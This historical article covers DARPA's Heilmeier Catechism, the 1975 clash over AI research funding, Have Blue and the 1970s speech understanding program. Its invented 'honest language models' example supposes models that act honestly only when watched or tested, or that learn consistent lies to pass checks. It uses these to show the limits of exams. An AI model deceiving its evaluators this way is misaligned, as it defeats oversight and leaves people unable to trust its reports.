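# The Heilmeier Catechism: Questions for Starting and Stopping Research Programs

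## The eight questions and the programs they were written for

The Heilmeier Catechism is a list of eight questions that the proposer of a research program answers before an agency funds it. George Heilmeier wrote it in the mid-1970s as director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for high-risk research for the US military. He was an engineer, known until then for inventing the liquid crystal display. He wrote the list partly because he was impatient with vague proposals for artificial intelligence research. DARPA still applies it to every program it considers, and many agencies modeled on DARPA have adopted it too.

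Seven of the questions concern the plan, and for the eighth the proposer must name, before the work starts, a "midterm" and a "final exam" that will show whether it is succeeding.

### What each question demands

The wording now in use comes from DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*.

1. *"What are you trying to do?"* The answer must contain "absolutely no jargon", so the proposer has to describe an end state that an outsider would recognize on seeing it. Technical vocabulary makes this easy to dodge: "advance the theory of adaptive systems" sounds like an objective and commits its writer to nothing.
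2. *"How is it done today, and what are the limits of current practice?"* An answer requires knowing the best existing method and where it breaks down. Without that, a team can measure its progress from zero and report a large gain over nothing.
3. *"What is new in your approach"*, and then *"why do you think it will be successful?"* Novelty is cheap. The second half calls for a reason, such as a pilot result, a calculation, or an advance in another field that makes possible what failed ten years ago.
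4. *"Who cares? If you are successful, what difference will it make?"* Here the proposer names people who would act differently if they had the result. That it would interest other researchers is not enough.
5. *"What are the risks?"* Proposers prefer to leave these out. Writing them down early also makes it harder to present a foreseeable failure as bad luck.
6. *"How much will it cost?"* The answer is a total, which rules out the small opening grant that grows by renewal.
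7. *"How long will it take?"* A program without an end date can always reply that it needs more time.
8. *"What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?"* The proposer fixes the measure while the results are still unknown, and so cannot pick a flattering one afterwards.

The list has gaps. The Learning Agency's *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0?* summarizes a discussion among former program managers in which Vincent Sabio, formerly of DARPA, pointed out that the first question covers a program's objective but not the problem behind it. A program can therefore meet its objective without making progress on the problem. Two later agencies, IARPA for intelligence and ARPA-H for health, have added questions about misuse, and ARPA-H has also added one about access.

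### Heilmeier's own wordings

Heilmeier's version was sharper than the present wording in two places. In the interview published as DARPA's *Dr. George Heilmeier* (2007), he recalled asking what difference success "beyond your wildest dreams" would make to national security. That phrasing separates the value of a result from the chance of getting it. If the difference would be small even with complete success, nobody needs to discuss feasibility. The present wording is milder and leaves out national security, so a funder in any field can use it. He also asked whether the proposer had a risk reduction plan, which is harder to produce than a list of risks because the proposer has to say which risk the team will attack first and how. He grouped cost, duration and the exams together as the "blocking-and-tackling" questions, after the basics of American football.

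Other versions date from his years running Bellcore, the research company that seven regional US telephone companies owned jointly. IndustryWeek's *1993 Tech Leader* (1993) printed nine questions, the extra one being "How do our customers get paid?" *Heilmeier's Catechism*, a version that gives his job title at Bellcore, asks for "the risks and the payoffs" together, as does *George H. Heilmeier*, a memorial tribute by Cheung and Howell (2017). The pairing leads a reader to weigh risk against possible gain and not count it as a fault in itself. DARPA's current list covers the payoff separately, in its fourth question.

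IndustryWeek also had Heilmeier answer the questions for a project of his own, a national information network. He readily described its aim, novelty and benefits. He saw regulation as the main risk, since he thought the project needed no major new inventions. He did not expect fiber-optic cable to reach every American home until well into the 2010s. The article does not include a cost estimate or any exams from him.

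In 2007, an interviewer asked Heilmeier how many projects had survived the questions. He could not remember, and suggested that a better question was how many had changed. He had read every funding order before signing it, sent back comments, and gone to argue with the people responsible. By his account, he used the questions at least as much to get proposals revised as to reject them, which makes their effect hard to quantify.

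### How a program runs

DARPA funds outside teams, called performers, and does no research itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), companies did 62 percent of the agency's research in fiscal 2020 and universities 18 percent, while about 100 program managers oversaw a budget of roughly $3 billion.

The central figure is the program manager, who serves a fixed term, designs a program, chooses the performers and can change or end their work. An appointment lasts two years and may run to four, according to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* Applicants submit a preliminary program concept that follows the Catechism. In *How to Unlock the Potential of the Advanced Research Projects Agency Model*, former DARPA director Arati Prabhakar (2021) estimated that working out good answers to the questions takes six to twelve months.

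Joshua Elliott, a program manager at DARPA from 2017 to 2023, described the next steps in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. The manager pitches the program to the agency's leaders. If they approve it, the program has a budget and a mandate. The manager then publishes a call for proposals, divided into technical areas, and picks one or more teams for each area. Everyone meets in person every six months, sometimes 200 people. Between meetings, the manager holds working calls and spends whole days at the teams' sites. The manager also briefs the agency's leaders on progress about once a year.

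A program typically lasts three to five years. Prabhakar wrote that the manager speeds up lines of work that show promise and redirects or stops those that do not. Elliott described spending $10 million to $12 million over four years on software that used hand-built language processing to extract causal relationships from text. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of the software with one, which did as well or better on the first attempt. He said his premise had been sound when he pitched it, but he had not foreseen how fast the field would move. An answer to "How is it done today?" can become outdated in the middle of a program, and a manager who can redirect money can respond before the program ends.

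Ending a whole program requires the agreement of the office director and DARPA's director, though the Congressional Research Service found that the agency's managers have far more influence over such decisions than their counterparts elsewhere in government. Staff turnover makes programs easier to end, but some critics blame it for duplicated work, because the people who remember the last attempt have left.

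Adam Russell, a former DARPA program manager who set up ARPA-H as its acting head, thinks the questions matter for ending programs as well as starting them. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he credited them with a "principled ruthlessness" that counters a government's tendency never to end anything. He had also seen people use them to justify choices they had already made by instinct. The questions can't prevent this, because a skilled writer can produce eight good answers for a program that is already approved.

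### Exams, milestones and peer review

A midterm exam is a test that the proposer names in advance and that is run partway through the program to help decide whether to continue. A final exam shows whether the program did what it set out to do. Both were easy to name for the stealth aircraft program, which gave Heilmeier his proudest moment at DARPA. Surface-to-air missiles were shooting down large numbers of aircraft, so the program set out to build a plane that radar could hardly find or follow. The designers minimized the radar reflection and accepted whatever aerodynamic performance remained. They gave themselves two years to get the plane into the air, and saved time by using the flight control system from an existing fighter, the F-16. They could see whether the aircraft flew, and instruments could measure how strongly it reflected radar.

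That reflection was a measurable proxy for the survival of pilots in a future war, which nobody could measure directly. It was a close proxy, since a missile crew that cannot track a plane has great trouble hitting it. Looser proxies risk distortion, in which work shifts toward what the exam measures and away from the aim it stands for.

The result of a failed exam can be as clear as that of a passed one. In 2011, DARPA's Falcon HTV-2, an unmanned hypersonic vehicle, exploded nine minutes into a planned 30-minute flight after large parts of its outer shell peeled off. The program ended that year.

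A milestone is a smaller, dated result that one performer has agreed to reach, such as a sensor of a given sensitivity by the ninth month. Managers use milestones to check whether each team is delivering, but a program can fail its exam even if every team meets its milestones, because the results together may not provide the capability that the manager promised. The Congressional Research Service uses "milestones" more loosely, for the tests that managers set before a program starts and use to decide on further funding. Some of those tests are midterm exams in Heilmeier's sense.

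It also matters who runs the exam. In Elliott's program on artificial intelligence that could coach small human teams, one group was responsible for building the test environment, designing the experiments and evaluating the AI that other groups had built.

Peer reviewers of a grant predict a proposal's impact before the work is done, whereas an exam checks what the work produced, so a proposal that reviewers rate highly can still fail its exam. At the US National Institutes of Health, at least three experts critique each application and give it a preliminary score from 1 to 9 for its likely overall impact, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). The review group generally discusses the better-scoring half, and the average of all members' final scores goes to the staff who plan the awards.

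DARPA's managers may consult peer reviewers but need not. In 2021 the Congressional Research Service contrasted them with managers at the National Science Foundation, who generally had to convene review panels and chose mainly by the panels' rankings. The difference has since narrowed a little. To speed up its awards for fiscal 2026, the foundation relaxed its usual practice of getting three or more reviews, according to the University of Utah's *Changes to NSF Peer Review Process*. Prabhakar thinks the ARPA approach would serve basic research badly and the usual ways of funding basic research do not lead to ARPA-style breakthroughs, so she does not regard either method as better in general.

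### An invented proposal: more honest language models

AI alignment research is work on getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who check them. Its final aim is hard to test because the systems that matter most may not exist yet, and because a capable system could behave well when it detects that it is being tested and differently on work no human can check.

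Suppose a researcher asks an agency for money to "make language models more honest". This example and all the figures that follow are invented.

The first question is hard to answer because "honest" could mean several things. A model that repeats a common error from its training data is wrong but not dishonest. The researcher has in mind something closer to a model that answers a question correctly in one conversation, then gives a false answer in the next because the user seems to want it. After some weeks, the objective is much narrower than the original title and plain enough for an outsider: "When a model can give the true answer, it does not give a false one just because the false one is rewarded."

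In current practice, developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers and check them on questions with known answers. This approach is limited because people favor answers that look right to them, so when people cannot check an answer, training may reward a convincing falsehood. The answer to "Who cares?" is anyone who relies on a model's account of its own work. The greatest success the researcher could hope for would let people ask a system more capable than themselves whether its plan was safe, and believe the reply.

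The researcher's new idea is a training method in which a second model asks the same question in many forms and penalizes contradictory answers. It is harder to say why this should succeed. The obvious risk is that the model learns to tell the same lie every time, which would avoid the penalty. A risk reduction plan can address part of this problem. Before the main work starts, the researcher runs a three-month pilot, planting known falsehoods in a small model and checking whether the training removes them or only makes them consistent.

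A program manager can answer the questions about cost and duration in an afternoon. Five performers at $800,000 a year for four years cost $16 million, and a separate evaluation team at $1 million a year brings the total to $20 million. But the estimate uses four years because the agency's programs usually run that long, and nobody knows how long the problem will take to solve.

For the exams, the evaluation team collects 2,000 questions that a model answers correctly when nothing is at stake, then asks them again under pressure. For example, a user insists on the wrong answer, or the model is told that a false report will earn a better rating. Suppose the untreated model switches to a false answer 30 percent of the time. To pass the midterm at month 24, the new method must reduce this to 15 percent or less, with no loss of accuracy and no rise in refusals to answer. If it fails, its funding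 stops. The final exam, at month 48, requires 3 percent or less on a newer model, under kinds of pressure that the performers have never seen.

These are respectable exams, and a program manager could run them. But they cover only questions the examiners can already answer, and the large benefit the researcher promised under "Who cares?" lies entirely in questions they can't. A model that has become honest would pass, but so would one that has learned to be truthful wherever someone might be checking. Failing is therefore strong evidence against the method, while passing is fairly weak evidence that it works in the case that matters most.

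The researcher could narrow the aim to fit the exam, promising only fewer false answers under pressure on checkable questions. The final exam would then measure the aim almost directly, but the answer to "Who cares?" would be much weaker. Or the researcher could keep the large aim and admit that the exam measures only part of it. Russell holds that many important problems suit an ARPA precisely because they lack any immediately credible measure of whether a solution will work, so keeping the large aim would not disqualify the proposal. Another former DARPA manager, Christian Macedonia, has suggested a question that would let proposers argue for an exemption from the whole framework. The honesty researcher would have a fair case for an exemption, but so would anyone who could write well about a vague idea, and Heilmeier wrote the questions with such proposals in mind.

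## DARPA's artificial intelligence research in 1975

The vague proposals that annoyed Heilmeier came from a few university laboratories that DARPA had supported for more than ten years without asking for much in writing. The money came from the agency's computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), and most of it went to a handful of institutions, chiefly MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002) describes an office with a director, a few program managers and one or two secretaries, which often approved proposals within weeks and sometimes within days. Many of the managers came from the laboratories they funded and usually went back after a few years. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, recalled that in the 1960s his group at Carnegie Mellon told the agency only in general terms what it planned to do, and then did what it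 thought was right.

Few people complained, because the office had a very good record. It had paid for early work on computer graphics, time-sharing (which lets many people use one computer at once), and the ARPANET, which grew into the internet. AI was slower to produce anything the armed forces could use, and it depended heavily on this one sponsor. According to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, the agency reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined.

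### Pressure before Heilmeier

The demand for military results predated Heilmeier, who took over DARPA around the beginning of 1975. Senator Mike Mansfield attached a provision to the defense appropriation act of 1970 that barred the Defense Department from basic research. Congress repealed it the next year, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. In 1972 Congress added "Defense" to the agency's name, which had been ARPA, though people kept using the old name for years, including in most of the 1975 correspondence. Larry Roberts, who ran IPTO at the time, said Mansfield's provision brought a lot of paperwork and pushed him to add development work to defend the research. When his office described AI to Congress, it wrote about possible impact and left out the theory.

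J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who had been IPTO's first director in the early 1960s, returned to run it in January 1974 and found he had much less freedom to start projects. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* quotes his complaint that Stephen Lukasik, the DARPA director before Heilmeier, would not accept a proposal without milestones. Licklider suspected that Lukasik thought every added milestone improved a proposal. One Stanford proposal had excellent ideas but did not fit what the agency then wanted, and its writers had to restructure it completely to add milestones. Years later, Les Earnest of Stanford objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries." That is true, but a team can schedule an attempt and a date for reporting the results.

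Licklider was also coaching his researchers in how to win the front office's approval. In about 1974 he answered a short outline from Newell with 27 pages of comments on what to drop and what to add so that the agency would approve it. The historian Arthur Norberg, who interviewed Newell for *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991), had seen the comments, but Newell did not remember them.

### Questions written on funding orders

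Heilmeier came to DARPA from the Pentagon office that oversaw defense research, where he had been responsible for electronics, physical sciences and computers. He called the agency "NSF West", after the National Science Foundation across the river, because he thought too much of its work was science without a military purpose.

Heilmeier's main tool was the DARPA order, the last document before the money went out. He recalled in 2007 that he went through the orders one by one, though some of his predecessors had stopped reading them (Heilmeier, 2007). In a 1991 interview with Norberg, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *Innovation's New Catechism*, he summarized the AI proposals as "Give us the money and we'll do good things." He wrote questions on them and would not approve them until he had answers. Some people told him that his job was to get the money to good people without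 asking questions, which he called irresponsible. In 2007 he told much the same story about a visitor from a university, and added that the AI researchers had sent him no reports that would let him judge their progress.

Both interviews took place long after the events and portray Heilmeier favorably. But Newell's description of the 1960s supports the main point, even though he was on the other side of the quarrel.

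The questions became a fixed list gradually. Roland gives a version with six questions, three of them about measurement: what would count as success, what the milestones and midterm exams are, and how Heilmeier would know that the work was progressing. That version omits cost and who would benefit, both of which appear in the list Heilmeier recited in 2007. In December 1993, IndustryWeek dated the list to more than 17 years earlier, which means 1976 or before. So the list may not have existed in anything like its present form in the spring and summer of 1975, when the argument over AI was at its worst.

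### The Easter Message

On Easter Sunday, March 30, 1975, Licklider began a long message to the researchers his office funded, which he sent that Wednesday. In *Retransmission of 'Easter Message' Earlier Sent to 'Ernest'*, Licklider (1975) warned them that the agency's leaders were devaluing basic research in favor of quick solutions to the Defense Department's current problems. He feared that DARPA would soon support only research that had a military "buyer" waiting to take it over.

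Licklider thought it reasonable for the new director, or any director, to ask what national defense had gained from the more than $50 million the agency had spent on AI over more than ten years. Most people who heard that question answered "I don't know" or "nothing", but IPTO had a better answer. AI research had produced programming techniques that were now in general use, a good part of time-sharing, and programs that in some areas performed as well as human experts or better. These included DENDRAL, which interpreted the output of mass spectrometers, MYCIN, which diagnosed illnesses, and MACSYMA, which did algebra and calculus. But defense administrators who asked about the payoff really wanted to know whether the research had produced intelligent weapons.

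Licklider described this as a difference between two frames of reference. He and his researchers took it as an axiom that a computer able to understand speech would matter enormously to the military. Heilmeier and his deputy did not, and asked who in the Defense Department needed the work and would pay for it now. Licklider called Heilmeier bright and energetic, and said he had been generous with his time. One colleague said of the effort to persuade him, "we are slowly holding our own with George."

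According to Licklider, the director wanted these things from IPTO:

- computers that could read Morse code through noise and other signals
- computers that could pick out key words in a stream of speech
- speech-understanding systems, if the military had a clear use for them
- a solution to the Defense Department's problems with software
- a real contribution to command and control, meaning the systems through which commanders get information and give orders
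- help for another DARPA office with sonar

Licklider then gave his own list, which overlapped with Heilmeier's more than his tone suggests. He also wanted better software, speech recognition and command systems. To these he added automatic interpretation of photographs, ways to handle very large databases, and a system that could guide a poorly trained mechanic through the repair of complex equipment. Most of these could also have been tested. For example, an examiner could give the mechanic a broken engine and see whether it ran afterwards. But Licklider's items would take longer, and fewer of them were things an officer was already asking for.

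By Tuesday morning, after another meeting with Heilmeier, he could report definite instructions. The agency would stop funding AI as open-ended research and redirect most of the work to "test or measure" how well the field could already serve real military needs. It wanted the National Science Foundation or another agency to take over the basic research, or at least to pay a fairer share of it. Some contracts would run for only another six months or so during the transition. Total AI funding would not fall for the time being, but it now had to cover applications as well, which left less for other AI work.

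This was close to a progress review of the whole field, held ten years after the work began and with no set standard for passing. By May the front office had also asked for an AI roadmap with objectives for both applications and science and some means of testing and evaluation.

Licklider was unsure whether to fight the change, contain it or join in, but he eventually proposed joining in. IPTO would build up an engineering wing so that a good idea from a university laboratory would reach military software in three years instead of thirty. He hoped each success would enlarge the budget for basic research as well as for applications. He also conceded that his office had always been weak at making its work known inside the department, and he thought basic science could not thrive if it was too inward-looking.

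Licklider left later that year. Newell said Heilmeier had forced him out, and Roland agrees, but the Easter Message shows that Licklider had already been planning to return to MIT in September. He was afraid that Heilmeier would replace him with someone mainly interested in applications. Heilmeier chose Colonel Dave Russell, a physicist who had been Licklider's deputy, without consulting the AI researchers, who were used to having one of their own in the job. Newell came to think Russell was a reasonable choice.

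### The Stanford proposal

John McCarthy's application shows how the new demands affected one laboratory. McCarthy ran AI research at Stanford and had invented Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used. In February 1975 he answered detailed comments from Licklider on a draft. In a surprisingly warm letter (Stanford AI Lab, 1975), he wrote that his group leaders now understood what ARPA wanted and why, and that one of them said the comments had "restored his faith in the government".

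He promised a revised version by March 6. It would open by explaining what AI was, which problems it might solve, and when. Scientists in other fields would be able to follow all of it, and non-scientists almost all of it. A new section would describe what the laboratory had achieved, and the technical material would move to appendices.

McCarthy refused to drop the technical material completely. He argued that without it he could not explain how his approach differed from other researchers' work or from his own group's earlier work. The present Heilmeier Catechism has the same difficulty, since proposers must answer the first question without jargon and explain what is new in answer to the third. In a specialized field, the new part may be a distinction that only specialists can see. Putting the technical material in appendices is a fair compromise if someone at the agency reads them.

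Licklider had also asked why the group used the programming languages Pascal and Algol. McCarthy replied that one of its aims was verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. He said this needs languages designed for the purpose, because every irregularity in a language complicates the proofs. For example, an IBM group in Vienna had written a formal definition of the language PL/I, which filled many volumes because the committees behind PL/I had left so many anomalies in the language. IBM declared the definition official, but as far as McCarthy knew, the people who built PL/I systems ignored it. He thought it too early to reform the languages the Defense Department used, because no one had yet shown that large programs could be verified.

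Licklider had to defend the proposal to people who were looking for weapons, so he also wanted to know whether the laboratory could remove every mention of chess. McCarthy answered with a remark by the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who had faced similar complaints and called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists used for much of their early work. McCarthy wrote that elephants are more useful than fruit flies, but nobody can keep a thousand of them in a bottle while studying their genetics.

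Chess was a proxy. A chess position is easy to set up and has clear rules, so a researcher can study reasoning on it many times over, which is impossible with a real battle or intelligence report. McCarthy knew the weakness of this argument and admitted that most chess programs had a sporting purpose, and that nobody learned much from their wins and losses. The programmers were working on winning and had stopped studying reasoning, which is a plain case of distortion. McCarthy's group wanted to use chess problems to get closer to the way people reason, and did not plan to write a chess program. He compared one of these problems to a problem in military intelligence.

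ARPA answered the full proposal on August 25, 1975, in a short message that McCarthy's sponsors also copied to Licklider. ARPA wrote that the total was well above its budget and that one section was still not as definite as it had requested. The changes to the computer vision work looked very helpful, but the agency was unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning because work on understanding mathematical proofs had "small bearing on tangible Defense problems". Two days later, Russell wrote that a final decision would have to wait for a budget review with the director on September 3.

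Headquarters had objected to the amount for formal reasoning and had not ruled the subject out. Its reason had nothing to do with an exam. The work had not failed a test or missed a date, as far as the message goes. It fell short on the question that Heilmeier later phrased as what difference success would make to national security. McCarthy did have an answer to that, since the Defense Department depended on software and verification might one day make it reliable, but the benefit was distant and depended on research that nobody had done yet. (Formal proof has since found a sponsor in the British agency ARIA, which pays for it as a way of making AI safe.)

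The queries came to McCarthy through Licklider's office and were not set out as a list of eight questions. Licklider disagreed with much of the new policy but was trying to get his researchers through it, and the queries mixed his own judgment with his guesses about what the director would accept. They still cover a good part of the later list: a plain statement of the aim, what the group had already done, what was new, how long it would take and who would use it. The process also fits Heilmeier's remark that the number of projects he changed mattered more than the number that survived. Stanford rewrote its introduction, redirected its vision research and faced a cut in funding for formal reasoning.

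### Have Blue: a flight within two years

Heilmeier focused mostly on work outside artificial intelligence. A few months into the job, he had picked six projects that he called silver bullets, meaning that they would make something possible for the first time or give about ten times the performance for the same price. He spent around three hours explaining them to Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger, who approved them all. The first was Have Blue, a stealth aircraft that had to fly within two years.

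The result of that exam would be clear to anyone, but the project had powerful opponents. The Air Force considered building airplanes its own business and refused to help. Heilmeier appealed to the Air Force's chief of staff, General David Jones. The officer who had told Heilmeier it would never happen was also in the room. Jones listened to the briefing, then turned to the officer and ordered him to help. Heilmeier stood at the end of the runway when the aircraft took off, and he kept two stones he picked up there.

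He thought the project had moved quickly because it rested on one fundamental idea, trading aerodynamic performance for a small radar reflection. Once the designers accepted this, much of the rest was engineering. In computer science, he said, "there were inventions that had to be made," and these took longer. An exam with a fixed date is better suited to a project whose principle is already known than to one that still needs its principle, where failure may show only that two years was a bad estimate.

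Another of the silver bullets, adaptive command and control, was a computing project, which complicates the comparison. At the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet, Heilmeier had seen that a commander who asked a question might wait a week for the answer. He wanted a system that would search the available databases and either answer or report that it had only related information. He later compared this to a search engine. By his own account, he and his colleagues hadn't "the foggiest idea" how to build such a system at the time, and the project did not deliver one while he was director.

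So Heilmeier was willing to back an idea without a convincing answer to why it would succeed, at least when its use to the Navy was obvious. McCarthy, by contrast, could explain his methods in detail, but headquarters saw little use for the results. This suggests that the question about importance counted for more in 1975 than the questions about method or exams.

### Morse code and sonar

Heilmeier recalled that the quarrel with the AI researchers ended when they agreed to work on a few near-term problems that DARPA thought important, and DARPA agreed in return to keep funding basic research in the field.

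One of the problems was Morse code, which the military still used heavily. Each operator has a recognizable rhythm, called a "fist", and Heilmeier wanted a computer to identify the sender as well as read the message. (Licklider's 1975 list mentions only reading the code.) The other problem was sonar. Underwater microphones recorded sound as wavy lines on paper, and a few experienced people in the Navy could recognize a submarine from them. Heilmeier wanted to automate this. The project was very probably HASP, an AI approach to sonar led by Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, which IPTO was joining at the time of the Easter Message.

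Both tasks suited an exam because people could already do them, so an examiner could compare the machine with a skilled operator on the same recording. They were also real AI problems, since the experts could not simply write down how they did them. Heilmeier called both efforts "reasonably successful" but gave no scores and did not say whether the Navy used the results. He was clearer about another benefit, which was that he could now tell Congress the research was producing something useful.

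Heilmeier said that each side "gave a little", but others remembered the bargain less fondly. Newell described a meeting in Washington at which Heilmeier lectured the researchers for several hours about what would change, and nobody argued. Norberg had heard from others that researchers did challenge Heilmeier, at a hotel near Dulles Airport, so there may have been two meetings, or people may have remembered the same one differently. Newell also believed that Heilmeier had begun by announcing that ARPA would do no more university research, but he had never seen this in writing, and it is harsher than the instructions Licklider recorded at the time.

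Marvin Denicoff, who supported computer science at the Office of Naval Research, gave the most negative account. According to Telepolis, he said Heilmeier set out to eliminate AI and asked JASON, a group of university scientists who advised the Pentagon, to examine the field. After a bitter political fight, Heilmeier backed down and settled for getting rid of the speech program. Heilmeier said only that he had brought in people to do evaluations because he did not understand part of the research.

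### Accountability or narrowing

The case for Heilmeier rests mostly on the faults of the system he inherited. DARPA had spent tens of millions of dollars on a few laboratories without formal competition, and sometimes without a proper proposal, and its officials could not tell the Defense Department what the money had bought. When Heilmeier asked, he got some useful answers. Researchers at Stanford welcomed the clearer criteria, at least in February. He also applied some of the same discipline to himself by telling Congress at budget hearings about the past year's failures as well as its successes. The Pentagon's legislative staff had advised against this, but he thought it made Congress trust him more.

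Heilmeier did not treat all computing as suspect. According to Roland, Robert Kahn, who managed the agency's work on networks, had no trouble justifying his programs. The networks visibly worked, which helped, and Kahn and Heilmeier's time together as graduate students may have helped too. Heilmeier even promoted special computers for running Lisp. DARPA's sixtieth-anniversary publication, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency: 60 Years*, lists AI among the efforts he "scaled up", though Newell would have disagreed. Both views could be right if they refer to different things, because Heilmeier wanted more AI in use and less open-ended AI research.

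At the beginning of the 1970s, about 60 percent of IPTO's money went to basic research and 40 percent to applied research. During Heilmeier's years, those shares roughly reversed while the total budget stayed flat. DARPA continued to fund basic research, as Heilmeier had promised, but with about a third less money, and inflation would have made the real loss larger.

Heilmeier was not responsible for the whole shift toward applications. All of IPTO's money had counted as basic research in the 1960s, so the office had already moved a long way toward applications before he arrived. The agency's total funding, adjusted for inflation, had also been falling since 1970. Some of the change may have been in how work was labeled, since Roberts had already been rewording his requests to satisfy Congress. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*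 still treats Heilmeier's tenure as the first prominent period in which DARPA took a narrow view of what was useful to the armed services. It adds that neither a narrow nor a broad view is inherently right or wrong, since such agencies have to adapt to their circumstances.

Membership of the main American association for AI, a special interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, according to the article in Communications of the ACM, so the wider field did not shrink. The losses fell mainly on a few famous laboratories, and people who had worked there later wrote the memoirs. However, membership is a poor measure of what people were free to study, because a field can grow quickly while its best-funded groups drop their longest-term work.

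The ARPANET is the strongest evidence for narrowing. Roland notes that IPTO developed it without military support or demand, and that the services took an interest only after it began to produce results. In 1966, when Roberts went to Washington to build it, nobody could have named an officer who needed it and would fund it immediately. A demanding director could easily approve it by 1975, but he would probably have rejected it if he had applied the same test in 1966.

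That test was stricter than today's "Who cares?", which a proposer may answer with any group of people and any date. In the version Licklider reported, the people had to be in the Defense Department and ready to pay immediately. Most of the harm he feared came from those two conditions. Requiring plain language, a stated aim and a report on progress would have done basic research very little harm, and he had been asking for much of that himself.

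When an interviewer asked Heilmeier in 2007 whether he had any regrets, he said he had concentrated so hard on the silver bullets that he had perhaps neglected other things, such as computer science. By then he had long since changed his mind about AI, which he promoted at Texas Instruments after he left the government. Some years after the quarrel, Licklider said he should have been more patient with Heilmeier, who had wanted to understand AI in the way he understood liquid crystals. Licklider doubted that anyone could have understood it that way, but he wished he had been able to give Heilmeier a physicist's presentation.

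## The speech understanding program, 1971 to 1976

Heilmeier inherited an AI program that already had numerical targets for 1976. In 1971, four years before he took over, DARPA began paying several teams to build computers that could understand spoken sentences. The agency committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund another five after that.

The idea had powerful opponents outside the agency. J.R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories published a letter in 1969 attacking the "mad scientist and untrustworthy engineers" who believed in such machines, according to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999). He also chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee that advised against the program. Newell said Pierce's letter had ended speech recognition research at Bell and nearly everywhere else. Some researchers still wanted to try, and at a meeting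 of DARPA's contractors they won over Larry Roberts of IPTO. Roberts told Newell that the program was too big to start unless someone told him it was a good idea. He asked Newell, who had never worked on speech, to chair a study group.

### The targets

Roberts wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. Newell's group, which included Licklider, cut this down to a list that it thought had "a moderate chance of success". Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980), reprinted the list. The main items were:

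- a vocabulary of 1,000 words, which the builders could select to a slight extent
- connected speech, with no pause after each word, from many cooperative speakers of General American English
- a quiet room, a good microphone and slight tuning for each speaker
- a highly artificial grammar and a highly constrained task
- errors of meaning in less than 10 percent of sentences
- processing in a few times the length of the speech, on a computer that could run 100 million instructions per second
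- a demonstration in 1976

The speed target was about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. Only errors of meaning counted, so a system could misrecognize a small word and still be scored as correct if it identified the correct request.

This specification was far more specific than anything DARPA's AI laboratories were used to. But it gave no numbers for "many" speakers, "slight" tuning or a "highly constrained" task, and nobody had to agree on what those terms meant until the results came in.

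The program also had a midterm evaluation, in which a steering committee visited every site to choose the best systems. The committee consisted of the lead researchers and some outside members, and Newell chaired it for most of the program. Only the outside members cast the final vote, and DARPA's managers then stopped funding the losing teams. "We killed our friends," Newell recalled. He counted as an outside member even though one of the competing teams was at his own university, Carnegie Mellon, which he admitted was a little inconsistent.

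### How the systems worked

Sounds alone are rarely enough to determine what someone has said. A listener may be unsure whether one word was "till" or "tell" and whether a later one was "rings" or "brings", which makes four possible phrases. All the systems therefore combined the sounds with knowledge of vocabulary, grammar and the subject under discussion.

Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon, divided that knowledge among separate programs. One proposed words, another joined words into phrases, and each wrote its guesses and their ratings to a shared database called the blackboard, where the other programs could use them. The system then worked outward from the short sequences of words it rated most likely. It badly needed grammar, because its first guesses from the sound included only about 75 percent of the words actually spoken, and the correct word ranked between fourth and fifth on average.

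The engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) built HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean", which answered questions about business trips and travel budgets. It resembled Hearsay-II, but a central control program called the other parts directly. The System Development Corporation (SDC) built a system for retrieving data by voice. SDC also worked on a joint system with the Stanford Research Institute, but nobody tested it.

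Harpy, Carnegie Mellon's other system, did most of its work before anyone spoke. A program turned the grammar into a network in which every path was a permitted sentence. It then replaced each word with a smaller network of its pronunciations and adjusted the sounds where one word runs into the next. The result had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours of computer time to compile. To recognize a sentence, Harpy moved through the network from left to right, scored each path against the sound, and dropped any path that fell too far behind the best one. With this method, called beam search, it usually examined only about 3 percent of the nodes.

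The Carnegie Mellon team developed Harpy from a series of systems it had built to learn from and then discard. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* (1977), Reddy estimated that a designer faced between a million and a hundred million combinations of choices, and said that nobody could judge one choice without a complete working system around it. Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), compared two of the earlier systems, Hearsay-I and Dragon, to find out which of their features mattered. Harpy combined the best of those features. The team first demonstrated it in September 1976, the month the program officially ended.

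### The scores

The steering committee visited the sites again, and each team ran its own system. Erman and colleagues took the results from a 1979 review by the speech scientist Wayne Lea. "Choices per word" is the average number of words the grammar allowed at each point. The last column gives millions of instructions per second of speech.

| System | Vocabulary | Choices per word | Test | Errors of meaning | Computing |
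|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 target | 1,000 | no figure | "many" speakers | under 10% | about 300 |
| Harpy | 1,011 | 33 | 184 sentences, 5 speakers | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 1,011 | 33 | 22 sentences, 1 speaker | 9% | 85 |
| Hearsay-II, looser grammar | 1,011 | 46 | 22 sentences, 1 speaker | 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 1,097 | 196 | 124 sentences, 3 speakers | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 1,000 | 105 | 54 sentences, 1 speaker | 76% | 92 |

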